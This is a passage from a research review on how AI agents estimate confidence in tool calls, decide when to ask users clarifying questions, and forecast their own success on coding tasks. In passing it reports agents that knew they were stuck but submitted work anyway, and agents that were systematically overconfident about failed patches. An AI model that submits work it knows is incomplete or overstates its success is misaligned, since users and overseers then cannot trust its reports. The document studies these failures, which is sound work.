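| Ten samples, grouped by exact text | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ten samples, grouped after parsing | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Asking the model whether the call is right | 0.68 | 0.71 |
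| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Sampling was the best method for most models in Bouchard and colleagues' tests on whole programs, but on tool calls it had no clear advantage over the product, which needs only one call to the model. The product's lead over sampling was statistically significant only when the test included unsuitable functions. On the other requests, drawing 30 samples or making them more random eliminated the product's lead, but took many times as much compute.

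One wrong answer suggests why sampling adds so little. Qwen2.5-7B was asked, among other things, for the market value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. It called the right function but added `year=1882`, an argument the function doesn't have. The token "year" had a slightly lower probability than its neighbours, but the alternatives were so much less likely that every sample contained the same mistake, and the samples differed only in their quotation marks. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 on tool calls, compared with 0.71 on ordinary factual questions, so repeated calls seldom differ in substance.

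The "meaningful tokens" in the table are those where the model makes a real choice: whether to call, which function, which arguments, what values, and how many of each. A short rule-based program picks them out. Using only these tokens improved calibration, but the gain in AUROC was not statistically significant. A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.091 for the product of the probabilities, and from 0.075 to 0.053 for the lowest probability. The average over all tokens had the worst calibration, because it stayed near 0.97 while fewer than 90% of the calls were right.

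A confidence score with an AUROC just under 0.8 is useful but misses many mistakes. On the hardest group of requests, 79% of the calls were right. When the researchers held back the 30% with the lowest confidence, measured by the product over meaningful tokens, 86% of the remaining calls were right. Out of 100 calls, this would hold back about 11 of the 21 wrong ones and 19 right ones, and about 10 wrong calls would still run.

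These were single requests to fairly small models, with every function listed in the prompt. The benchmark also scores only calls a model made, so it can't measure confidence in a decision not to call.

### Comparing the model's layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally only the last layer's hidden state becomes text. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, asked whether the earlier layers could help to estimate confidence in a tool call. (MICE stands for "model-internal confidence estimators", and CATs for "calibrating agents with tools".)

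They converted every layer's hidden state into text with the step that the model normally applies only at the end. For layer $i$ and position $t$ in the call, the resulting token is

$$y_t^{(i)}=\arg\max_v\big(h_{t-1}^{(i)}W_{\text{out}}\big)_v$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(i)}$ is the layer's hidden state at the previous position and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for each possible token $v$. When a user asked about rain in Sydney over the next five days, layers 5 and 15 of a 32-layer model gave gibberish. Layer 25 gave fragments such as "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 31 was close to the final call, `forecast_weather` with the location Sydney and five days.

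MICE is based on the hypothesis that a call that takes shape gradually deserves more trust than one that changes abruptly in the last few layers. It measures how similar each layer's text is to the final call, then feeds those similarities and the product of the token probabilities into a classifier trained on 1,500 calls already marked right or wrong. The better of the two classifiers tested was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

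To judge the result, Subramani and colleagues defined a measure they call expected tool-calling utility. It assigns a value to each of four outcomes: running a right call ($u_R$), running a wrong one ($u_W$), holding back a right one ($u_M$, a missed call) and holding back a wrong one ($u_A$). If $p$ is the chance that the call is right, running it is the better choice when $p\,u_R+(1-p)\,u_W$ exceeds $p\,u_M+(1-p)\,u_A$, which gives a threshold:

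$$p>\tau=\frac{u_A-u_W}{(u_R-u_M)+(u_A-u_W)}$$

Suppose a correct payment is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −9, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent should pay only if it is more than 90% confident that the payment is correct. If failing to make a correct payment leads to a late fee and is therefore worth −2, the threshold drops to 75%. In the experiments, doing nothing was always worth 0 and a wrong call was worth −1/9, −1 or −9, so the thresholds were 10%, 50% and 90%.

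The test data had 750 requests for 50 tools, and a call counted as right only if it exactly matched the reference. The table gives the average utility per proposed call, on which an agent that never calls anything would score 0. The "recalibrated" column uses the product of token probabilities, adjusted to match past success rates.

| Model | Cost of a wrong call | Token probabilities | Recalibrated | MICE |
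|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | −0.323 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | −0.129 | 0.017 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | −0.579 | 0 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | −0.209 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | −1.528 | 0 | 0.013 |

Raw token probabilities are dangerous when mistakes carry a heavy penalty, because the agent runs many calls it shouldn't. Recalibrating them makes the agent safe but nearly useless, because its confidence hardly ever reaches the 90% needed to run a call. MICE does better than both, but its score of 0.024 is small. An agent would get the same score by running 33 right calls and one wrong one out of 1,000 proposed. For the smallest model, MICE's advantage at the highest penalty was not statistically significant. When the penalty for a wrong call was only 1/9, all the methods scored about the same, because running nearly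 every call was the best policy.

MICE and the recalibrated probabilities had similar calibration errors, so the difference in utility comes from MICE's better discrimination. It is less clear how much the layers contribute to this. In the random forest, the ordinary token probability was about three times as important as any other input. In the logistic regression, the simpler of the two classifiers, the token probability did about as well alone as with the layers added. When Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on tools missing from its training data, its performance fell to that of recalibrated token probabilities. A team that often adds tools would have to keep collecting labelled calls. It would also need access to the hidden states, which companies with closed models don't give their customers.

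### Reading the hidden state directly

Later researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the call is wrong directly from the hidden state, without converting it to text. Running the probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the hidden state.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained probes on the last layer of three models and reported accuracies of 73% to 86%. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B was 86% accurate, but 76% of that model's calls were right, so approving every call would have been 76% accurate. The probe caught 53% of the wrong calls. For Qwen 7B, the probe was 74% accurate, below the 83% from approving every call. Generating the call three times and checking for agreement was about 94% accurate for all three models. Ye and colleagues found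 much weaker results for sampling, so the value of repeated calls may depend heavily on the data.

Yeats and colleagues trained probes on every fifth layer and found that the middle and later layers usually worked better than the last one. Most models had an AUROC above 0.80, and models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those with around 8 billion. Token probabilities averaged 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones.

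Much of this could come from recognising the programming language. The test mixed 600 requests for Python functions with 150 for Java and JavaScript, where the models made far more errors. The strongest model, watt-tool-70B, was right about 97% of the time in Python and 68% in the other two languages. A detector using only the function's language would have an AUROC of about 0.79 for that model. A second test, with Python functions only, is better evidence that probes pick up something more, because the AUROC for detecting wrong argument values was above 0.9. But when the researchers trained a probe for wrong values on one of the two datasets and applied it to the other, the best AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75.

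False alarms are also a practical problem. Probes that caught 90% of the wrong calls also flagged about 34% of the right ones on the largest models, and 50% to 60% on the smaller models. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 100 are wrong. At the 34% rate, a person would receive 396 warnings, 306 of them about calls that were right.

### Whether to call, and which function

Probes can also run before the model has written anything. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks ranging from easy arithmetic to questions about invented events. They made each model answer without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the answer was wrong. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted whether a tool was necessary with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

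The models didn't act accordingly. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model to use tools sparingly could also prevent calls it needed. Sun and colleagues instead used the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply, such as a statement that it can solve the task directly. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that the hidden state also indicates whether the model is about to call a tool, which is different from whether it needs one.

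This research is about avoiding unnecessary calculations and searches. Its results may not extend to payments, which no model can make without a tool. Whether the agent should pay Ana depends on what the user wanted, not on what the model can work out on its own.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's hidden states can help predict whether it will choose the wrong function, before it writes any of the call. Wu, Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states from a few example requests for each tool, then measured how close a new request was to each average. The model was more likely to make a wrong call when the request was almost equally close to two tools. The gap between the two predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on three models.

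The gap might show that a request for `send_payment` also resembles one for `request_payment`, but it can't show which Ana the user means. It may also reflect the wording of the request more than anything specific to the model's decision, since a separate program that read only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden state did.

### When the tool itself is unreliable

Even a correct call can return a wrong result. Suppose the agent looks up Ana's account number before paying her, and the address book has an old one. The model copies that number into the payment call with a token probability close to 1, because copying is easy. The estimate for the payment call is therefore high, even though the money will go to the wrong account.

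Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, worked out how to add the tool's uncertainty to the model's. They treat the process as a chain: a question $x$ leads to a call $a$, the tool returns a result $z$, and the model gives an answer $y$. If the answer depends on the call only through the tool's result, the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

$$H(y\mid x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)+H(a\mid x)-H(z\mid y,a)-H(a\mid x,y)$$

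The first three terms are the uncertainty in the answer once the tool has replied, the uncertainty in the tool's result, and the uncertainty in the call. The last two, which are very hard to compute, subtract the uncertainty that remains about the result and the call once the answer is known.

The researchers therefore proposed a shortcut for cases where the question makes the right call obvious and the answer follows almost directly from the tool's result. The fourth term is then close to zero and the third and fifth roughly cancel, leaving $H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)$, the uncertainty in the model's answer plus the uncertainty in the tool's result.

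One test used questions about iris flowers. Sarah wants one species and Emma another, and the model has to say who will pick a flower with certain measurements. The tool classifies the flower. If it assigns equal probability to three species, its entropy is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. But once the model receives one species as the result, it may answer "Sarah" every time, so its own entropy is zero. The model's entropy alone therefore leaves out the tool's uncertainty, which the sum of the two entropies includes. In the other test, the model had to say which treatment a patient should receive, based on a diabetes classifier.

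| Test and model | AUROC, model's answer only | AUROC, tool only | AUROC, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Llama 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Iris, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Iris, Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes, Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The sum was at least as good as either part, but in two of the six cases it barely improved on the tool's uncertainty alone. Each test had only 150 synthetic questions, and the researchers set aside 30 of them to fit a more complicated estimate, which did worse. The set-up also favoured the tool's uncertainty, because the "classifier" was a lookup table they had programmed to guess at random on half the questions and to favour the right class on the rest. Its entropy therefore showed almost exactly when it was guessing, whereas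 a bank's address book has no comparable signal that an entry is out of date.

The shortcut also leaves out uncertainty about the call itself. That was reasonable for questions that list every measurement the tool needs, but with `send_payment`, the uncertainty about which Ana to pay is uncertainty about the call. An agent would have to estimate it separately and add it back.

For tools that don't report their own uncertainty, *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?* (Mao, 2026) proposes comparing what the tool returns with what the model expected. If the model's token probabilities pointed to a successful lookup and the tool returned an error, the agent's confidence would drop. The proposal sorts results into broad categories such as success, error and empty, so an outdated but normal-looking account number would still be classed as a success.

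## Turning doubt about a plan into a question

An agent that is unsure which Ana to pay can ask "Do you mean Ana Ruiz or Ana Soto?" instead of expressing its doubt as a number. It still needs some measure of its uncertainty to decide when to ask. Robotics researchers found a way to make that decision with a statistical guarantee.

### Asking when more than one action remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) studies robots that use a language model to plan their next action. The model receives a person's instruction and a text description of the scene. In one example, the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal bowl that could start a fire.

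In the KnowNo method, the model first writes four different next actions, labelled A to D. A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. Because every answer is a single token, an action doesn't score lower just because it is long.

The scores may be badly calibrated, so the researchers don't take them at face value. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs a collection of $N$ past scenarios in which someone has marked the right option. If $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the score that the model gave to the right option $y_i$ in scenario $x_i$, then

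$$\kappa_i = 1-f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

is large when the model gave the right option a low score. The user chooses a tolerable failure rate $\epsilon$. The method then finds a cut-off $\hat q$ and keeps a set of options $C(x)$ for each new scenario $x$:

$$\hat q=\text{the }\tfrac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil}{N}\text{ quantile of }\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N,\qquad C(x)=\{y: f(x)_y\ge 1-\hat q\}$$

With 400 past scenarios and a tolerable failure rate of 15%, $\lceil 401\times 0.85\rceil$ is 341, so $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest of the 400 values. If $\hat q$ is 0.70, the right option scored at least 0.30 in 341 of the past scenarios, and from now on the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30.

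Suppose the model scores the options for the microwave instruction as follows: the plastic bowl 0.52, the metal bowl 0.41, a nearby plate 0.05 and "an option not listed here" 0.02. (One of the five options is omitted for simplicity.) Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.90 and the metal one 0.08, only the plastic bowl would have passed, and the robot would have picked it up without asking. The robot also asks for help if no option passes.

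A user who tolerates fewer failures gets a lower threshold and more questions. At a threshold of 0.04, the plate would have stayed in the set too.

### What the guarantee covers

If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs. The chance that it passes the threshold is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. That figure is an average over all the sets of 400 scenarios the researchers might have collected. To be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for the set they did collect, Ren and colleagues aim for a higher percentage when they set the threshold. By their formula, they must aim for about 89% to guarantee 85%.

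When the set includes the right option, the robot carries it out if it is the only one, and otherwise the person picks it from the list. The plan fails only if the threshold excluded the right option. For plans with several steps, the researchers calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score that any correct step received, so the guarantee applies to the entire plan.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's scores being accurate, because a weaker model leads to more requests for help. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B. In the kitchen scenarios, its plans were still right 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

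The guarantee does depend on several other assumptions. New tasks must resemble the calibration tasks, as with Platt scaling. The person must answer correctly, the text must describe the scene fully, and the robot must be able to carry out its chosen action. The 85% is also an average over all tasks, so a robot could succeed with nearly every clear instruction and much less often with unclear ones.

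The table gives the results with real robots. "Simple Set" is a comparison method that adds options in order of score until their total score reaches a target. The researchers tuned that target so that both methods would plan equally well and their help rates could be compared.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
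| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets, but the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The robot also asked for help often, partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. In the multi-step sorting task, it asked for help at 58% of the steps, compared with 72% when using Simple Set.

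The assumptions would be harder to meet with coding agents. A team's tasks change as its software grows, so old cases become a poorer guide to new ones. Planning a large program also rarely means choosing among five short options.

### "I may not manage this" and "I do not know what you want"

KnowNo asks the person a question whenever several options remain, whatever the reason. The person may not have said which bowl to use, or the model may lack the information that metal is unsafe in a microwave. GPT-3.5's extra questions came from its bias toward certain letters, which a clearer instruction would not have fixed. As with the login patch, an unclear request and a lack of skill call for different responses.

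Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report these two doubts separately. Before choosing an action, the agent rates its "request uncertainty" from 0 to 1. A 0 means the request has only one correct interpretation, 0.5 means it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then proposes an action and gives its confidence that the action will make progress. If the request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting.

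The agents worked in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks in each. Matsnev made half the tasks underspecified, for example by deleting "black" or "leather" from a shopping request or changing a household task to "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about one of these tasks received the original request.

In the table, precision is the share of tasks the agent asked about that were underspecified, and recall is the share of underspecified tasks that it asked about. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The figures in brackets are the F1 of agents that could also ask questions but reported only a single confidence score.

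| Model | Shop: precision | Shop: recall | Shop: F1 | Household: precision | Household: recall | Household: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 0.15 (0.13) | 94% | 48% | 0.64 (0.37) |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 0.61 (0.12) | 59% | 93% | 0.72 (0.77) |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 0.76 (0.41) | 74% | 61% | 0.67 (0.09) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 0.51 (0.07) | 56% | 74% | 0.64 (0.43) |
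| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 0.25 (0.17) | 71% | 73% | 0.72 (0.30) |

Separating the two doubts raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 in the shop and from 0.39 to 0.68 in the household. When half of the tasks are underspecified, an agent that always asks has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.67. The new method did much worse than this agent in the shop and about the same in the household.

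F1 does not count correct decisions not to ask, so accuracy is a useful second measure. The agents decided correctly whether to ask in 68% of household tasks, clearly better than always asking, but in only 49% of shopping tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's shopping figures imply that it asked about roughly 84% of the complete requests and only 26% of the underspecified ones. Some of those seemingly needless questions may have been reasonable, since the scoring treats every unaltered shopping request as complete.

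The extra reporting also seems to have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Across five sets of tasks and five models, agents succeeded 28.6% of the time on average when they reported a single confidence estimate and 27.0% when they reported the two separate estimates. DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks fell from 54% to 23%. Matsnev found that agents using the new method sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action itself.

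The threshold of 0.5 was also set by hand and has no guarantee like KnowNo's. Lowering it to 0.25 hardly changed the average F1, but raising it to 0.75 cut the average to 0.29 in the shop and 0.50 in the household.

### Whether coding agents notice that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. A language model shortened each one, removing details such as error messages and code samples. The agent received either the full or the shortened version and could ask questions. The "neutral" prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, while the "strong" prompt said the agent's success depended on having all the details.

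| Model | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Missed gaps" is the share of shortened reports where the agent asked no questions, and "needless questions" is the share of full reports where it asked any. Only Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both. Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although its coding ability was close to Sonnet 4's. The shortened reports were also vaguer than most real incomplete reports, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

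These models are now old, but newer ones still missed many gaps in a harder test. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions, many of which become apparent only during the work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database seems clear until the agent finds that nothing in the database defines "quick".

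Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% of those in the software tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% and 24%, respectively. When Claude had to ask its questions without access to the databases, it found only 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, so an agent that asks everything at the start will miss a lot. Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to a question. In 45% of the cases in one category of failure, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

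One possible remedy is to make a second agent responsible for noticing gaps. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) reports that this arrangement beat a single agent, which succeeded on 61.2% of tasks. The two-agent system also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones. But *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the approach brought little improvement on short programming problems. The average F1 for asking the right questions was 0.27, compared with 0.25 when the coding agent decided for itself.

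Training may help more. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model became better at asking questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

### Choosing questions that matter

An agent can notice that a request is incomplete and still ask the wrong question. In HiL-Bench, 43% to 74% of the models' questions did not address any of the gaps the researchers had planted. Those figures somewhat overstate how many questions were wasted, because the benchmark also counted sensible questions about anything else as irrelevant.

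Fang and colleagues measured how often two widely used coding tools, Claude Code and OpenHands, asked questions about complete tasks when both ran on Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked at least one question on 5% of the 80 complete tasks, and OpenHands did so on 32.5%. But because Claude Code rarely asked questions, it also missed important ones. On incomplete tasks, it asked only 6% of the questions the researchers had listed as important, compared with 8% for OpenHands.

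One way to find better questions is to check whether their answers would change the program. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asks a question when programs sampled for the same request behave differently, but mistakes in the programs can also cause these differences. In tests by Fang and colleagues, only 17% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched an important question that it had not already asked.

CONTRA starts with candidate questions. For each one, the model writes two plausible answers, then three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. All six programs run on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question if at least two of the three programs in each group produce the same output and the two groups' outputs differ.

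For the login patch, one possible question is "Should customers whose stored username has a capital letter be able to log in?" Patches written for "yes" would accept Ana's login and those written for "no" would reject it, so the question is worth asking. Asking whether the new code should be in a separate function would not be worthwhile, because the answer makes no difference to any login. Differences in behavior between the two groups of patches suggest that the request is unclear, while differences within a group suggest that the model has trouble writing the program.

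Across four models, agents asked 38% of the important questions with CONTRA and 19% when they decided for themselves. Precision was also slightly higher with CONTRA, at 45% against 42%. The method requires six programs for every candidate question that reaches this stage, but a version that needs less computation tests only the candidates that the agent is about to ask.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) compared questions whose answers appeared in the full bug report with questions whose answers did not. A user can usually answer "What URL appears in the error message?" but not "What internal error handling logic failed?" The researchers trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to ask relevant, answerable questions. A coding agent that received the answers fixed 36.8% of the bugs, about as many as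 when GPT-5 asked the questions. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

### How much the answers help

In *Ambig-SWE*, getting answers to their questions raised agents' success rate on shortened reports by up to 74% relative to working without answers. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The researchers required the agents to ask questions for this comparison, so the gains measure how much answers help an agent that does ask.

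*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested more recent models on 100 projects based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The researchers told the agents to clarify critical details. Each agent could question a simulated client for as long as it chose, but then had to build the software without further contact.

| Model | No questions | After asking the client | All requirements given |
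|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These success rates give a rough measure of the two kinds of doubt. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25 of the 100 projects even when it had all the requirements, and 94 when it could not ask anything, so missing information accounted for about 69 of the failures. Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between these two conditions. The effect may be larger than in ordinary work, because the tests required specific inputs and outputs that an agent could often learn only from the client.

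GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models, completed 67% of the projects after asking questions. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time, depending on the model. Each project had about five requirements, and failing any one meant failing the project.

Risks multiply in the same way in HiL-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. A typical task has four gaps in its information. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of finding each gap, it would find all four about 13% of the time in a single attempt.

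Simulated users answered the questions in all these coding experiments. They had the full specification, replied at once and never lost patience, so the gains with real users could be smaller.

The benefit of asking also depends on whether the agent could have guessed the answer. HiL-Bench uses gaps that an agent cannot fill by guessing, and the models solved almost none of its tasks without asking. Guessing worked much better on the programming problems Fang and colleagues used. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the important questions instead of 15%, but the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%.

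## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

Even an agent that has all the requirements fails at some projects, and a client would like to know in advance which ones. The most direct way to find out is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. This is another use of verbalised confidence, but the agent now estimates whether a whole run will succeed, including steps it may not have taken yet.

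### What the agent can see

A forecast depends on what the forecaster knows when someone asks. Before an agent starts on the login error, it has only the developer's request and the existing code. Halfway through, it also has its own edits and the output of the commands it has run. At the end it has a complete patch, but it still doesn't know what customers will complain about next week.

If $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen by step $t$, and $Y$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the ideal estimate is

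$$c_t=\Pr(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

This definition implies that the average of the ideal estimates over many runs equals the base rate at every step. If 30 of 100 runs succeed, the average should be 30% at the start, in the middle and at the end, while the individual estimates move towards 0% or 100%. The definition also implies that the expected Brier score can't get worse as a run goes on, because a forecaster can always ignore new information. Real agents' estimates often have neither property.

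In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates from all three stages. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks from real projects, where a solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but could not run or change it. What else it received depended on the stage:

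- Before the run, it had the task description and the original code.
- During the run, it had the record so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the run, it had the task description and the finished patch, already applied to the code.

The points during the run can be identified only after it ends, because the halfway step depends on the run's total length. A live system would have to query the agent at fixed intervals instead.

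Two months earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had questioned the working agent itself. After every tool call, the agent had to estimate how likely it was to resolve the issue with its remaining calls. It gave one more estimate after submitting its work.

### Forecasts and reviews of the same tasks

All three models in the February study were overconfident. Agents that reviewed the finished patches predicted success 73% of the time for GPT (the true rate was 35%), 77% for Gemini (22%) and 61% for Claude (27%). For the "bug search" rows below, the researchers told reviewers to look for faults first.

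| Model | Estimate | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the run | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | Review of the patch | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | Bug search | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the run | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Review of the patch | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | Bug search | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
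| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the run | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | Review of the patch | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | Bug search | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Always stating the base rate would have given Brier scores of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Every estimate in the table did worse. The errors also tended toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

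Forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews of the patch for all three models, although the reviewers had more information. The difference could easily be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 for the forecasts and 0.42 to 0.67 for the reviews, and for GPT the two intervals overlapped even more. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, a few different outcomes could reverse the order.

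Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewing agent becomes more confident when a patch looks plausible. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the run, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because the solution needed the exact name of an internal browser setting, which it had no way to look up. After reading the patch, the reviewing agent judged the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

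A forecast made before any work can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but not good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A review could in principle do both. The study had only one patch per task from each model, so it can't show whether the reviewers detected anything about the patch itself.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the run, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks (counting an estimate of 50% or more as a prediction of success), but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's, so favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

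### Doubt in the middle of a run

The average estimates moved a great deal during the run, although the averages of calibrated estimates would have stayed at the true rate throughout.

| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Review of the patch | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
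| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Falling confidence brought GPT's and Gemini's averages closer to their actual success rates, but it did little to distinguish the runs that would fail from those that would succeed. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. At each point, the average for runs that went on to succeed was within 0.05 of the average for runs that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (by 0.46) than in failed ones (by 0.38). At the 75% mark its AUROC was 0.52, so a rule that stopped the runs with the lowest confidence would have stopped successful and failing runs almost equally often. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

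Barkan and colleagues found drift in the opposite direction. Their third experiment tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of repairs to real projects, with a limit of 70 tool calls. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the run and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which raised AUROC, and then gradually rose on tasks they would fail, which lowered it. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

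It is unclear why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other. A newcomer reading an unfinished record mostly sees what is still missing, while an agent partway through its own work may mostly see what it has achieved. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, and neither compared both kinds of agent on the same runs.

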